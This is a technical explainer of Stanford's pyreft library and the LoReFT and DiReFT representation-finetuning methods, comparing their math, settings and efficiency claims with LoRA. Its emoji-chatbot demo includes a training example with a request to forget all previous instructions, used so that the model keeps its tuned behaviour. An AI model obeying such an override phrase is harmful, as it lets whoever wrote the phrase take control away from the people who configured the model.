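# pyreft: Stanford's library for representation finetuning (ReFT) of language models

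## How LoReFT edits a model's hidden representations

pyreft is an open-source Python library for adapting language models to new tasks. Researchers at Stanford University released it in April 2024, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, described the methods that it trains. The name is short for representation finetuning: the weights of the model stay as they were, and training produces small edits to the vectors that the model computes while it runs. The library works with any pretrained language model on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and it runs on top of pyvene, an earlier Stanford library for changing the internal state of a network. Its main method is Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT, or LoReFT.

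### The residual stream and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In Meta's Llama-2 7B, d is 4,096. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden representation, h. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. A 2026 review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* writes this step as xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + m(xᵢ). Researchers call the running sequence of vectors the residual stream. Each layer also has an attention mechanism, which lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so a change at one position can affect the vectors at every later position.

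Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Full finetuning updates every weight, so each task produces a model as large as the original. One such copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) methods train far fewer numbers, and the most widely used is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

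LoRA works on the model's weight matrices. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a matrix W₀, LoRA computes

W₀x + BAx

and trains only A and B. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The product Ax squeezes the input into r numbers and B spreads them out again, so the change can act in at most r dimensions. Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, and start B at zero, which means that the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. Once training ends, one can add BA to W₀, store the sum, and run the adapted model at the speed of the original. With r = 4 and two matrices adapted in each layer, the file for one GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

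### Copying part of one representation into another

LoReFT came out of interpretability research on what representations encode. The standard experiment in that research is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on a "source" input and records a representation, then runs it on a "base" input and replaces the corresponding representation with the recorded one. If the output changes as it would if the base input shared some property of the source, the recorded representation encodes that property.

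Early versions of the experiment swapped whole neurons, which are individual coordinates of the vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can miss structure that the network does have. Its example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical AND on inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false. The first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. The network then adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive.

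With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, copying the first neuron's value from the source changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The output is then −0.26, so the answer stays false. It would have become true if the first neuron stored the first input. Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly equal to the first input. Copying that coordinate from the source and then restoring the rotation turns the answer to true. The network stores the two inputs separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' axes.

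Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It rotates the vectors, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The right rotation for a real model isn't known in advance, so their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to learn one that gives the swaps their predicted effects. The original search learned a full square matrix, which takes a lot of computation when the vectors are long. A variant in *RAVEL* (2024) takes less because it learns only the few directions that the swap needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the other direct forerunner of LoReFT, applied the search to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA, and made the number of directions learnable too.

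With only r directions, the swap fits in one line. Let h be the base representation and s the source:

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The matrix R has r rows and d columns. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two stand at right angles. They span a subspace, an r-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space in which h lives. Rh is a list of r numbers that give the position of h within that slice, and Rs gives the position of the source. The bracket is the move from one to the other, and Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns the move back into a vector of length d. Everything in h outside the slice stays as it was. (Wu and colleagues write b for the base, a letter that they use again, with another meaning, in the next formula.)

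### From a copied value to a learned one

An experimenter needs a source input because the question is what the source's values do. For finetuning there is no source, only a task and examples of good answers. LoReFT therefore keeps the formula and replaces the copied part, Rs, with a value that training supplies, Wh + b:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W is a matrix of the same shape as R, but its rows don't have to be orthonormal, and b is a bias vector of r numbers. Training adjusts R, W and b. R determines which part of the representation to overwrite, and W and b determine the new values from h.

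Because R has orthonormal rows, RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the edited vector by R therefore gives Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b, so the edit exactly replaces the old value in the slice with the target value.

For example, let d = 3 and r = 1, with R = [1, 0, 0], W = [0, 0.5, 0], b = 2 and h = (3, 4, 5). The slice is the first coordinate, and its value Rh is 3. The target Wh + b is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. The difference is 1, and adding it along the first coordinate gives (4, 4, 5). The result would be the same if h were (10, 4, 5). If R were [2, 0, 0], which has length 2 instead of 1, the edit would overshoot. The original h would become (−1, 4, 5), and R times that vector is −2, not the target of 4.

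Wu and colleagues also define a simpler method, DiReFT, that drops both the orthonormality and the subtraction:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

With the same numbers, W₂ = [1, 0, 0] and W₁ = [0, 0.5, 0], DiReFT adds 4 to the first coordinate, whereas LoReFT replaces that coordinate's value. DiReFT therefore changes (3, 4, 5) to (7, 4, 5) and (10, 4, 5) to (14, 4, 5).

Wu and colleagues define an intervention as a function Φ, a set of token positions P, and a layer l. After layer l runs, the library applies Φ only to the representations at the positions in P, and the later layers use the edited representations. A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, no two of which may act on the same position in the same layer. In the 2024 experiments, P consisted of the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The generated tokens were not edited directly, so the interventions affected them only through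 attention. On the project page, Stanford NLP describes the resulting control over long answers as unexpected.

R and W have rd parameters each and b has r, so one LoReFT intervention trains 2rd + r parameters. For r = 4 and d = 4,096 that is 32,772, and Stanford NLP's guide to the library shows pyreft printing this number for a single rank-4 intervention on Llama-2 7B, about 0.0005% of the model. LoRA at rank 4 trains 2rd parameters, or 32,768, on one square matrix of the same width. Since a single edit of either kind trains almost the same number of parameters, LoReFT can only use fewer than LoRA by making fewer edits or using a lower rank.

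### Which terms matter

Wu and colleagues tested the formula by removing its terms one at a time. They trained each variant on arithmetic word problems, the benchmark on which LoReFT did worst, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the first LLaMA. They averaged accuracy over four test sets and three runs.

| Version | Formula | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |
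| Without orthonormality | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| Without the subtraction | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| Without either (DiReFT) | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| Constant target value | h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Constant added vector | h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |

The scores in the first three rows differ by at most 0.6 points on either model, and runs of a single version typically varied by about half a point. So accuracy hardly depends on orthonormality, which makes the overwriting exact, or on the subtraction, without which the edit would not overwrite anything.

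The bracket in LoReFT, Wh + b − Rh, equals (W − R)h + b. Since W can take any value, so can W − R, and the version without the subtraction can produce every edit that LoReFT can. In the worked example, DiReFT with W₁ = [−1, 0.5, 0] turns (3, 4, 5) into (4, 4, 5), and it matches LoReFT for every other h too. Dropping orthonormality adds no new edits either, because W₁ and b can compensate for any stretching or skewing of the rows. The first four versions can therefore express exactly the same edits, so any differences in their scores come from training, including where the parameters start, what path they take, and which settings the experimenters chose. The settings differed in the comparison where DiReFT scored two points lower on the smaller model. DiReFT used settings tuned for it, with edits in eight layers, while the other versions used LoReFT's settings, with edits in every layer. The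 40.6 is therefore a fair score for DiReFT as a method, but poor evidence about the effect of the missing terms.

Input dependence does improve scores. Adding a constant vector shifts every representation by the same amount, and on the 7B model this scored 11.3 points below full LoReFT. Some of that gap may be due to size, since an edit without W has only half the parameters. The last two rows have equal parameter counts and differ only in the subtraction, which adds 5.8 points on the 7B model and 7.9 on the 13B model. The subtraction matters here because, without W, −Rh is the only term that depends on the input. It is redundant when W is present. On the 13B model, a constant target value came within 2.2 points of full LoReFT, so even this limited input dependence recovered most of the benefit.

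### LoRA on an identity map

DiReFT's formula looks much like LoRA's, and Wu and colleagues described DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations at certain positions. LoRA itself cannot act there because it needs a weight matrix to modify, and the residual stream has none, since it carries each vector from one layer to the next unchanged.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, made the resemblance exact and extended it to LoReFT. Carrying a vector along unchanged is the same as multiplying it by the identity matrix I. Collecting the terms of LoReFT for a single vector gives

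Φ(h) = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

which is LoRA's W₀ + BA with I in the place of W₀, Rᵀ in the place of B and W − R in the place of A, plus a bias. In effect LoReFT inserts a matrix that the network never had, one that does nothing, and applies LoRA to it. Li and colleagues prove that the edits within reach are all those of rank r or less, bias included. One difference lies in the starting point. LoRA begins at no change, whereas pyreft gives W and b random initial values, so that an untrained LoReFT already overwrites its slice of the representation with an arbitrary function of h.

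On any single vector, LoReFT can do nothing that LoRA couldn't do with a matrix in the right place. Wu and colleagues saw LoReFT's novelty in the choice of which positions to edit. Standard LoRA changes a weight matrix, which the model applies to every token it processes. Wu and colleagues held that existing PEFT frameworks had no notion of time or sequence. They even counted RED, a close relative of LoReFT that scales and shifts the hidden representations themselves, as a kind of adapter because it acts at every position.

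Because LoReFT edits only selected token positions, it cannot be merged into the model's weights after training as LoRA can. A weight matrix applies the same transformation at every position, so it cannot treat the first token of a prompt differently from the fortieth. Li and colleagues name position as the main obstacle to merging, though not the only one. Even an edit at every position usually could not be merged, because all the later layers read the residual stream directly, with no single weight matrix in between to absorb the edit.

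*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper by several of the same researchers, treats position as a setting that any method can have. It defines an adapter by its function, the parts of the model whose output it changes, and the positions at which it acts. Under that definition, LoRA acts on weight matrices and ReFT acts on the identity map at a given layer, and either can cover the whole sequence or only the prompt. The researchers built and tested a LoRA that acts only on the prompt. For their ReFT, they used DiReFT, which omits LoReFT's subtraction and orthonormal rows, because they found it "most effective".

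## Training an intervention with pyreft

To train a LoReFT intervention, a user chooses a model, a layer, one or more token positions and a rank, and supplies examples of the behaviour they want. The library's standard demonstration trains an intervention that makes a chatbot answer only in emojis. It appears in Stanford NLP's guide and, with a few additions, on the library's Python Package Index page, pyvene's *pyreft*.

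### The emoji chatbot

The starting model is Llama-2-chat 7B, a version of Llama-2 that Meta had already trained for conversation. The user loads it from Hugging Face in the ordinary way, or in a compressed 4-bit form if memory is short. A few lines then define the edit and attach it:

```python
edit = pyreft.LoreftIntervention(embed_dim=4096, low_rank_dimension=4)
config = pyreft.ReftConfig(representations={
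    "component": "block_output", "layer": 15,
    "intervention": edit, "low_rank_dimension": 4})
reft_model = pyreft.get_reft_model(model, config)
```

The component "block_output" is the hidden representation, the vector that a layer outputs. Layers are counted from zero, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 32. The last line returns a wrapped model in which training can change the edit's 32,772 parameters but none of the 6.7 billion original weights.

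Each of the ten training examples pairs a question with a string of emojis. "Why is the sky blue?" appears twice, once alone and once after a request to forget all previous instructions, and has the same answer both times. The script puts each question into the model's chat format, and a helper function finds the position of the last prompt token, where the edit will act.

Training then works like any other finetuning on next-token prediction. The model is given the prompt and the correct answer, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct answer token. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers above the edit to R, W and b, the only numbers the optimiser updates. All ten examples fit in one batch, so 100 epochs, or passes over the data, are 100 updates. The run took 36 seconds. The logged loss was 0.90 at update 20 and 0.016 at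 update 40. It ended at 0.0014, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for each correct token on average.

A loss that low on ten examples could be pure memorisation, as Stanford NLP points out. Small edits can memorise text. In an earlier version of the package page, pyvene's *pyreft*, a rank-1 edit with 4,097 parameters learned to reproduce a 100-word paragraph about Stanford's language-processing group from the prompt "GO->".

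Stanford NLP tried the chatbot on a question outside the training set, whether people find poodles or doodles cuter. It replied with four emojis: a dog, a block of digits, a speech bubble and a maple leaf, so the format carried over. The dog suits the topic, but the other three don't obviously answer anything, and a single reply can't show how often the model would reply in words instead.

Saving the result stores the edit and its settings, but not the model, on disk or in a Hugging Face repository. To use the edit again, one loads the original Llama-2-chat, then attaches the edit with `ReftModel.load`. In *ReFT*, an edit with 4,097 parameters took up 17.5 kilobytes. At the same size per parameter, the chatbot's edit would take up about 140 kilobytes.

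### Hooks and token positions

pyvene does the work of changing the model's vectors while it runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, present it as a general tool for interventions on models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The user names a component of the network and a function to apply there. The function can be fixed or have trainable parameters.

pyvene attaches the function through a hook, a piece of code that PyTorch runs whenever that component produces its output. For the chatbot, the component is layer 15 and the function is LoReFT. pyreft adds the LoReFT and DiReFT functions themselves, along with the tools for preparing data and training.

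The hook needs to know which positions to edit, and R, W and b don't contain that information. The last prompt token may be number 30 in one prompt and number 75 in another. During training the data helper supplies the right number for each example. When generating, the caller has to supply it:

```python
last = prompt["input_ids"].shape[-1] - 1
_, reply = reft_model.generate(
    prompt, intervene_on_prompt=True, max_new_tokens=512,
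    unit_locations={"sources->base": (None, [[[last]]])})
```

The label "sources->base" comes from interchange interventions, where the caller gives positions in both a source and a base input. LoReFT has no source input, so its source positions are `None`. The three nested lists run over interventions, prompts in the batch and token positions, so a model with four interventions needs four entries in the outermost list. For longer selections, pyreft has a helper that turns a code such as "f5+l5" (the first five and last five tokens) into a list of positions. A wrong position that still falls inside the prompt would probably raise no error, and the hook would edit a token position where the intervention was not trained.

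The edit runs only while the model processes the prompt. The final vector at the last prompt position determines the first emoji, so the edit affects that emoji directly. It affects the later emojis through attention.

### Choosing layers, positions and rank

A single edit at one token is enough for a quick demonstration, but the *ReFT* researchers found that it always did worse than editing several tokens. Editing too many tokens could also hurt performance, apparently by slowing training. The researchers edited tokens at both ends of the prompt, and when a prompt was too short for both groups, they split it roughly in half between them.

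*ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models* advises starting with an edit in every layer, then removing layers until the balance between accuracy and size is acceptable. It suggests starting with a rank below 32, such as 4, since a higher rank adds parameters without always improving the result. It also recommends sharing one edit between the start and end of the prompt, which halves the parameter count and sometimes raises accuracy. The paper leaves tuning the learning rate, warm-up, dropout and weight decay until last because these mattered much less in its authors' experience.

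The researchers searched for good settings on LLaMA-7B using two kinds of task. For arithmetic, they scored each setting on 300 problems held out from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For instruction following, they used Alpaca-Eval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Setting | Values tried for arithmetic | Values tried for instruction following |
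|---|---|---|
| Tokens at each end of the prompt | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Rank | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Layers | three different sets of 8, or all 32 | 2, 3 or 4 layers |
| One edit shared by both ends | yes, no | yes, no |
| Learning rate | seven values from 0.00009 to 0.003 | 0.0009 |
| Epochs | 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 |

On arithmetic, LoReFT did best with an edit in each of the 32 layers, shared across token positions. Its reported size, 0.031% of the model, implies rank 8. DiReFT did best with unshared rank-16 edits in only eight layers, applied to eleven tokens at each end of the prompt. Both configurations have 2,097,408 parameters if "unshared" means one edit for the start of the prompt and one for the end. The paper's formal definition gives every token position its own edit, which would make DiReFT eleven times its reported size.

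For instruction following, both methods did best when they edited the first five and last five prompt tokens in layers 3, 9, 18 and 24, using rank 4 and sharing one edit between the two groups of tokens in each layer. However, the reported number of trained parameters for the resulting chat model, 0.0039% of Llama-2 7B's total, is twice what those settings require and matches separate edits for the two groups. Anyone reproducing the model should therefore check the sharing option.

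These values are reasonable starting points, but the searches don't show that they are the best. Better values may lie outside the ranges searched, since rank 8 was the lowest rank and eleven tokens the most in the arithmetic search, and four layers was the largest set in the instruction-following search. The arithmetic scores were also too noisy to separate settings that differ by a point or two, because with 300 problems and an accuracy of around 25%, the standard error of a score is about 2.5 percentage points.

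The library also allows designs that neither search covered. pyvene lists a single edit that acts on the joined vectors of the last two tokens, and another that changes the last token based on how similar two other representations are.

### Starting from an unchanged model

Some of the 2024 advice on rank may reflect a fault in the original code. W and b start at random values, so LoReFT changes the model even before training. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues argue that early training is therefore wasted on recovering the model's original performance. In their tests of the original code, raising LoReFT's rank did not reliably improve results, and they think the random start is probably why. This is plausible because a higher rank lets the untrained edit disturb more dimensions.

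The proposed remedy for LoReFT is to start with W = R and b = 0. Wh + b − Rh is then zero for every h, so the edit leaves h unchanged. For example, if R and W both start as [1, 0, 0], the target for the vector (3, 4, 5) is 3, which is already its first coordinate.

In DiReFT, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), b and one of the two matrices must start at zero. The paper's appendices differ on which matrix. In one, W₂ starts at zero and W₁ has orthonormal rows, while another reverses these roles. Either choice leaves the model unchanged at the start. Setting both matrices to zero would too, but then every gradient would be zero and training could not begin.

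The second part of the remedy multiplies the edit by 1/√r, so that the same learning rate suits every rank. The first update of the Adam optimiser moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Each of the r numbers inside the bracket therefore changes by about the same amount, which makes the length of the combined change proportional to √r. Without the factor, the first step of a rank-16 edit would be four times as long as that of a rank-1 edit.

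This calculation relies on W₂ starting with orthonormal rows and W₁ starting at zero. If W₂ starts at zero instead, the same reasoning gives a first step roughly proportional to r, which would require a factor of 1/r. The disagreement between the appendices therefore matters to anyone reimplementing DiReFT, even though both versions start from an unchanged model.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues compared the old and new versions of LoReFT and DiReFT on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 50,000 examples from Tülu-3, a general instruction-following dataset, and measured the loss on 500 others. They tried ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. In the new versions, the best learning rate stayed almost the same at every rank (0.0003 for DiReFT on the 8B model and 0.001 in the other cases), while in the old versions it changed with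 rank. Raising the rank also had erratic effects with the old LoReFT but not with the new one.

The comparison changed the starting values and the scale factor together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The edits also covered every token, including generated ones, whereas the 2024 experiments edited a few prompt tokens. Still, the result casts doubt on the advice to choose the rank first and the learning rate last. With the old code, someone who compares ranks at a single learning rate could reject a higher rank that only needed a different rate.

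### Releases and the 2026 rewrite

Version 0.1.0 of the package doesn't contain the fix. According to DepScope, a package-tracking service, that version was released on 4 February 2025, fifteen months before the PreFT paper, and was still the newest around the start of May 2026. Users can correct LoReFT's starting point by copying R into W and setting b to zero before training, but the scale factor requires changing the intervention's code.

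Development was busiest in the first year. According to the release notes on the *Pyreft* page of Safety, a software-security company, version 0.0.6 added support for Llama 3 and compressed models. It also restored an orthogonal initialisation after training had become unstable. Version 0.0.9 allowed training to be split across several GPUs, and 0.1.0 fixed a saving problem that this change had caused. At the end of May 2026, the newest version of pyvene on PyPI, the Python Package Index, was 0.1.8, from May 2025.

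pyreft is designed to work with any language model on Hugging Face, but according to DepScope, pyreft 0.1.0 requires exactly version 4.45.1 of transformers, the Hugging Face library that contains the code for each model architecture. That version dates from autumn 2024, so a standard installation generally can't load architectures that Hugging Face added later.

Many people use Hugging Face's PEFT library to train LoRA. In 2024, *ReFT* cited PEFT as an example of a library that enforced weight-based updates and lacked flexible edits to representations. The two libraries can be used together, because pyreft can wrap a model that already has a LoRA adapter, but the user has to switch LoRA's training back on afterward. In pyvene's example, LoRA trains 32,768 parameters in layer 15 and LoReFT trains 32,772.

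Lanpouthakoun and colleagues rewrote pyreft's interface for their 2026 experiments, and in their paper they direct readers to a separate Stanford repository, preft. The new `ReftModel` class imitates its counterpart in PEFT. It freezes the base model, inserts edits at the layers the user lists, and has `save_pretrained` and `from_pretrained` methods. Users can switch the edits off and on to compare results. Common training and evaluation tools can use the wrapped model like an ordinary one.

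The researchers also built a modified copy (fork) of vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently for many users. vLLM compiles each layer's computation in advance and replays it, so inserting an edit in the usual way would break the compilation or produce outdated results. In the fork, the edit is part of the layer, and a mask prepared beforehand marks the tokens to change. The caller names an adapter with each request and doesn't need to work out token positions. During reinforcement learning, the trainer can send updated edits to the program without restarting it.

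The fork supports models in the Llama and Qwen2 families, with LoRA, LoReFT or DiReFT, and can spread a model over several GPUs in one machine. The researchers have not tested it with other architectures, with pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among GPUs, or with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the main one to check. It can apply an intervention only to all prompt tokens or to all tokens, including generated ones. It therefore doesn't support the emoji chatbot's edit at the last prompt token or the 2024 pattern of editing a few tokens at each end of the prompt.

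## Testing the efficiency claim against LoRA

According to *ReFT*, its methods are 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA. These figures are the share of a model's parameters that LoRA trained divided by the share that LoReFT trained. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the shares were 0.239% and 0.015%, a ratio of about 16. On commonsense questions they were 0.826% and 0.031%, a ratio of 27. The figure of 65 comes from one instruction-following run at half of LoReFT's chosen rank, where the shares were 0.1245% and 0.0019%. At the chosen rank, the ratio was 32.

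These ratios measure efficiency only if LoReFT performs as well as LoRA, and if LoRA really needed the parameters it had.

### The 2024 scores

The table gives average scores on each benchmark. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length and the direction of the weight vectors separately.

| Benchmark | Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
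| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | – | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | – | 49.6 |
| Instruction following | Llama-2 7B | 81.48 | – | 85.60 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | – | 84.2 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | – | 88.2 |

The commonsense benchmark combines eight multiple-choice datasets, with about 170,000 training questions, and the model must answer without any reasoning. LoReFT beat LoRA on all four models. About a third of its lead on LLaMA-7B came from HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 on that dataset and LoRA scored 78.1.

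On arithmetic word problems, the model writes out its working, and only the final answer counts. LoReFT scored lower than LoRA overall on both models, most clearly on GSM8K, where LLaMA-7B got 26.0% right with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. LoReFT did better than LoRA on AQuA (21.4% to 18.9%), but AQuA questions have five options, so both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt's representations loses influence as the answer gets longer.

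For instruction following, *ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models* trained Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored for quality, and measured its win rate on Alpaca-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge. LoReFT had a higher win rate than LoRA and full finetuning (80.93%), and it still reached 81.91% with only 1,000 training examples. The GLUE tests used RoBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text instead of writing it, and LoReFT and LoRA scored about the same.

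### Copied baselines

Wu and colleagues ran LoReFT themselves but copied the LoRA and DoRA scores from earlier papers. On GLUE, the result depends on which paper supplies LoRA's scores. The main comparison takes them from the paper that introduced RED. An appendix takes them from the paper on VeRA, another LoRA variant, which covers six of the eight tasks. On those six tasks, a LoRA of the same size on RoBERTa-base averages 83.4 in the RED paper and 86.6 in the VeRA paper. LoReFT scores 83.6 in the appendix, so it either roughly ties with LoRA or trails it by three points. The VeRA figure is probably inflated, because the VeRA researchers picked the best training epoch using the same data they reported scores on.

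LoReFT also trained for longer. On commonsense tasks, it trained for six epochs, while LoRA and DoRA trained for three. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three epochs and the same number of updates, LoReFT scored 79.5 on LLaMA-7B and 83.1 on LLaMA-13B, so extra training does not explain its lead. On arithmetic, cutting training from twelve epochs to three lowered its LLaMA-7B score from 42.6 to 39.3, putting it further behind LoRA.

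The learning rate is a more serious problem. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, on commonsense, mathematics, coding and instruction following, the best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of one another. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points on GSM8K at a very low learning rate, but plain LoRA's best score across eight learning rates was higher than that of most of the variants.

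Lee and colleagues did not test LoReFT, but their result affects its commonsense lead, because the LoRA scores in that comparison come from the DoRA paper. If tuning would have brought LoRA level with DoRA, a fair LoRA score would be about 78 on LLaMA-7B, which would cut LoReFT's lead from 5.5 points to 2.1, and about 85 on Llama-3 8B, which would cut it from 5.8 to 1.4. LoRA may be able to improve further. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with the learning rate tuned on the same training set with Llama-2 7B, changing how the optimiser scales LoRA's updates brings a further benefit.

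The instruction-following baseline has a different weakness, which is that its LoRA probably covered only the attention matrices. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) compared full finetuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that it covered all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward part of each layer (the MLP). LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse, even when its rank was raised to match the parameter count. The LoRA that LoReFT beat by four points in the 2024 instruction test trained 0.1245% of Llama-2 7B, or about 8.4 million parameters. That is exactly the size of a rank-16 LoRA on two attention matrices per layer, or a rank-8 LoRA on four, and no LoRA that included the MLP at a uniform rank would give the same total.

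### LoRA at the same size

In the commonsense test, LoRA trains 0.826% of the model's parameters, which corresponds to rank 32 on five matrices in every layer. At rank 1 on the same matrices, it would train about 1.75 million parameters, or 0.026% of the model, slightly less than LoReFT's 0.031%. The comparison doesn't include a rank-1 run, so it cannot show that LoRA needs 27 times as many parameters as LoReFT.

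Lanpouthakoun and colleagues compare LoRA and DiReFT at more closely matched parameter counts, but with different training data. In the Tülu-3 experiments with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they tested LoRA at several learning rates alongside the corrected DiReFT, which they applied in every layer and at every token. Their LoRA covers seven matrices per layer, so at rank 1 it has as many parameters as DiReFT at rank 10. The table shows the best loss on held-out examples, where lower is better.

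| Method and rank | Trained parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiReFT, 1 | 0.26 million | 0.639 |
| DiReFT, 8 | 2.1 million | 0.627 |
| LoRA, 1 | 2.6 million | 0.624 |
| DiReFT, 16 | 4.2 million | 0.624 |
| DiReFT, 32 | 8.4 million | 0.622 |
| LoRA, 4 | 10.5 million | 0.617 |
| LoRA, 16 | 41.9 million | 0.613 |
| DiReFT, 256 | 67.1 million | 0.618 |

The methods perform about equally at around 2 to 4 million parameters. With more parameters, LoRA does better, and DiReFT at rank 256 has a higher loss than a rank-4 LoRA with less than a sixth as many parameters. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 16 lowers its loss by only 0.011, so comparing a high-rank LoRA with almost any small method that works will produce a large parameter ratio.

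Other results from the same experiments are also close. On OpenThoughts, a dataset of long reasoning answers, the loss of a rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.2 1B (1.393) falls between those of DiReFT at rank 8 (1.402) and rank 16 (1.375). The researchers also trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no prior instruction tuning, and averaged its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. DiReFT at rank 16 scored 52.7 and LoRA at rank 1 scored 49.6, although DiReFT had the higher loss. On the 1B model, LoRA scored 0.2 points higher than DiReFT.

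These results don't support a general efficiency advantage of 15 to 65 times. They don't directly refute the 2024 results either, which came from LoReFT on a few prompt tokens and from other datasets. ReFT does make it possible to train very few parameters. DiReFT at rank 1 has a tenth of the parameters of the smallest LoRA in the table, and its loss is only 0.015 higher.

### Mathematics

Later work confirmed LoReFT's weakness in arithmetic on newer models. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) finetuned five Llama and Qwen models, each on 5,000 examples. After finetuning on word problems, LoReFT averaged 4.5 to 8.5 points below LoRA on three test sets, and 3.6 to 8.1 points below the same models before finetuning. All five models had already gone through instruction training and solved most of the problems, so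 LoRA had little room to improve them and stayed within a point of their original scores.

To find the cause, Liang and colleagues studied a ReFT model that scales and shifts the representations, as RED does. They had this model begin the answers to 100 GSM8K problems and the original model finish them. The more the ReFT model wrote, the worse the final answers became, so part of the damage happens in the first steps of the reasoning.

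The edits also interfered with numbers. Earlier research found that language models store the size of a number along a direction in their representations. Liang and colleagues pushed representations along this direction while the model added four-digit numbers, and pushes beyond a certain strength caused more than five errors per thousand sums. More than a thousand of the trained model's edits exceeded that strength. But confused or forgotten numbers made up only 18.4% of the model's errors, so this interference can't be the main explanation.

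Their remedy trains only on the opening tokens of each answer, edits only early generated tokens, and limits the size of the edits. It beat LoRA on word problems for all five models, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Representation edits can therefore work for mathematics, but the method is a modified RED, so the result doesn't show that the same changes would fix LoReFT.

### The cost of training and running one model

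LoReFT trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, but its memory saving is proportionally much smaller. Each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes during training if its value, its gradient and the Adam optimiser's two running averages are all 32-bit numbers. On LLaMA-7B, LoRA's 56 million parameters therefore take 0.9 gigabytes and LoReFT's 2.1 million take 0.03. Both methods must also hold the frozen weights, which take about 13 gigabytes in 16-bit form. LoRA already avoids most of the memory use of full finetuning, so LoReFT can save only a small part of what remains.

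Training time depends mainly on how many tokens pass through the whole model and little on the number of trained parameters. LoReFT's best commonsense result took six epochs of training, while LoRA's took three. The clearest saving is in storage. In 16-bit form, LoRA's commonsense adapter would take up 112 megabytes and LoReFT's about 4, which matters to someone who keeps thousands of them.

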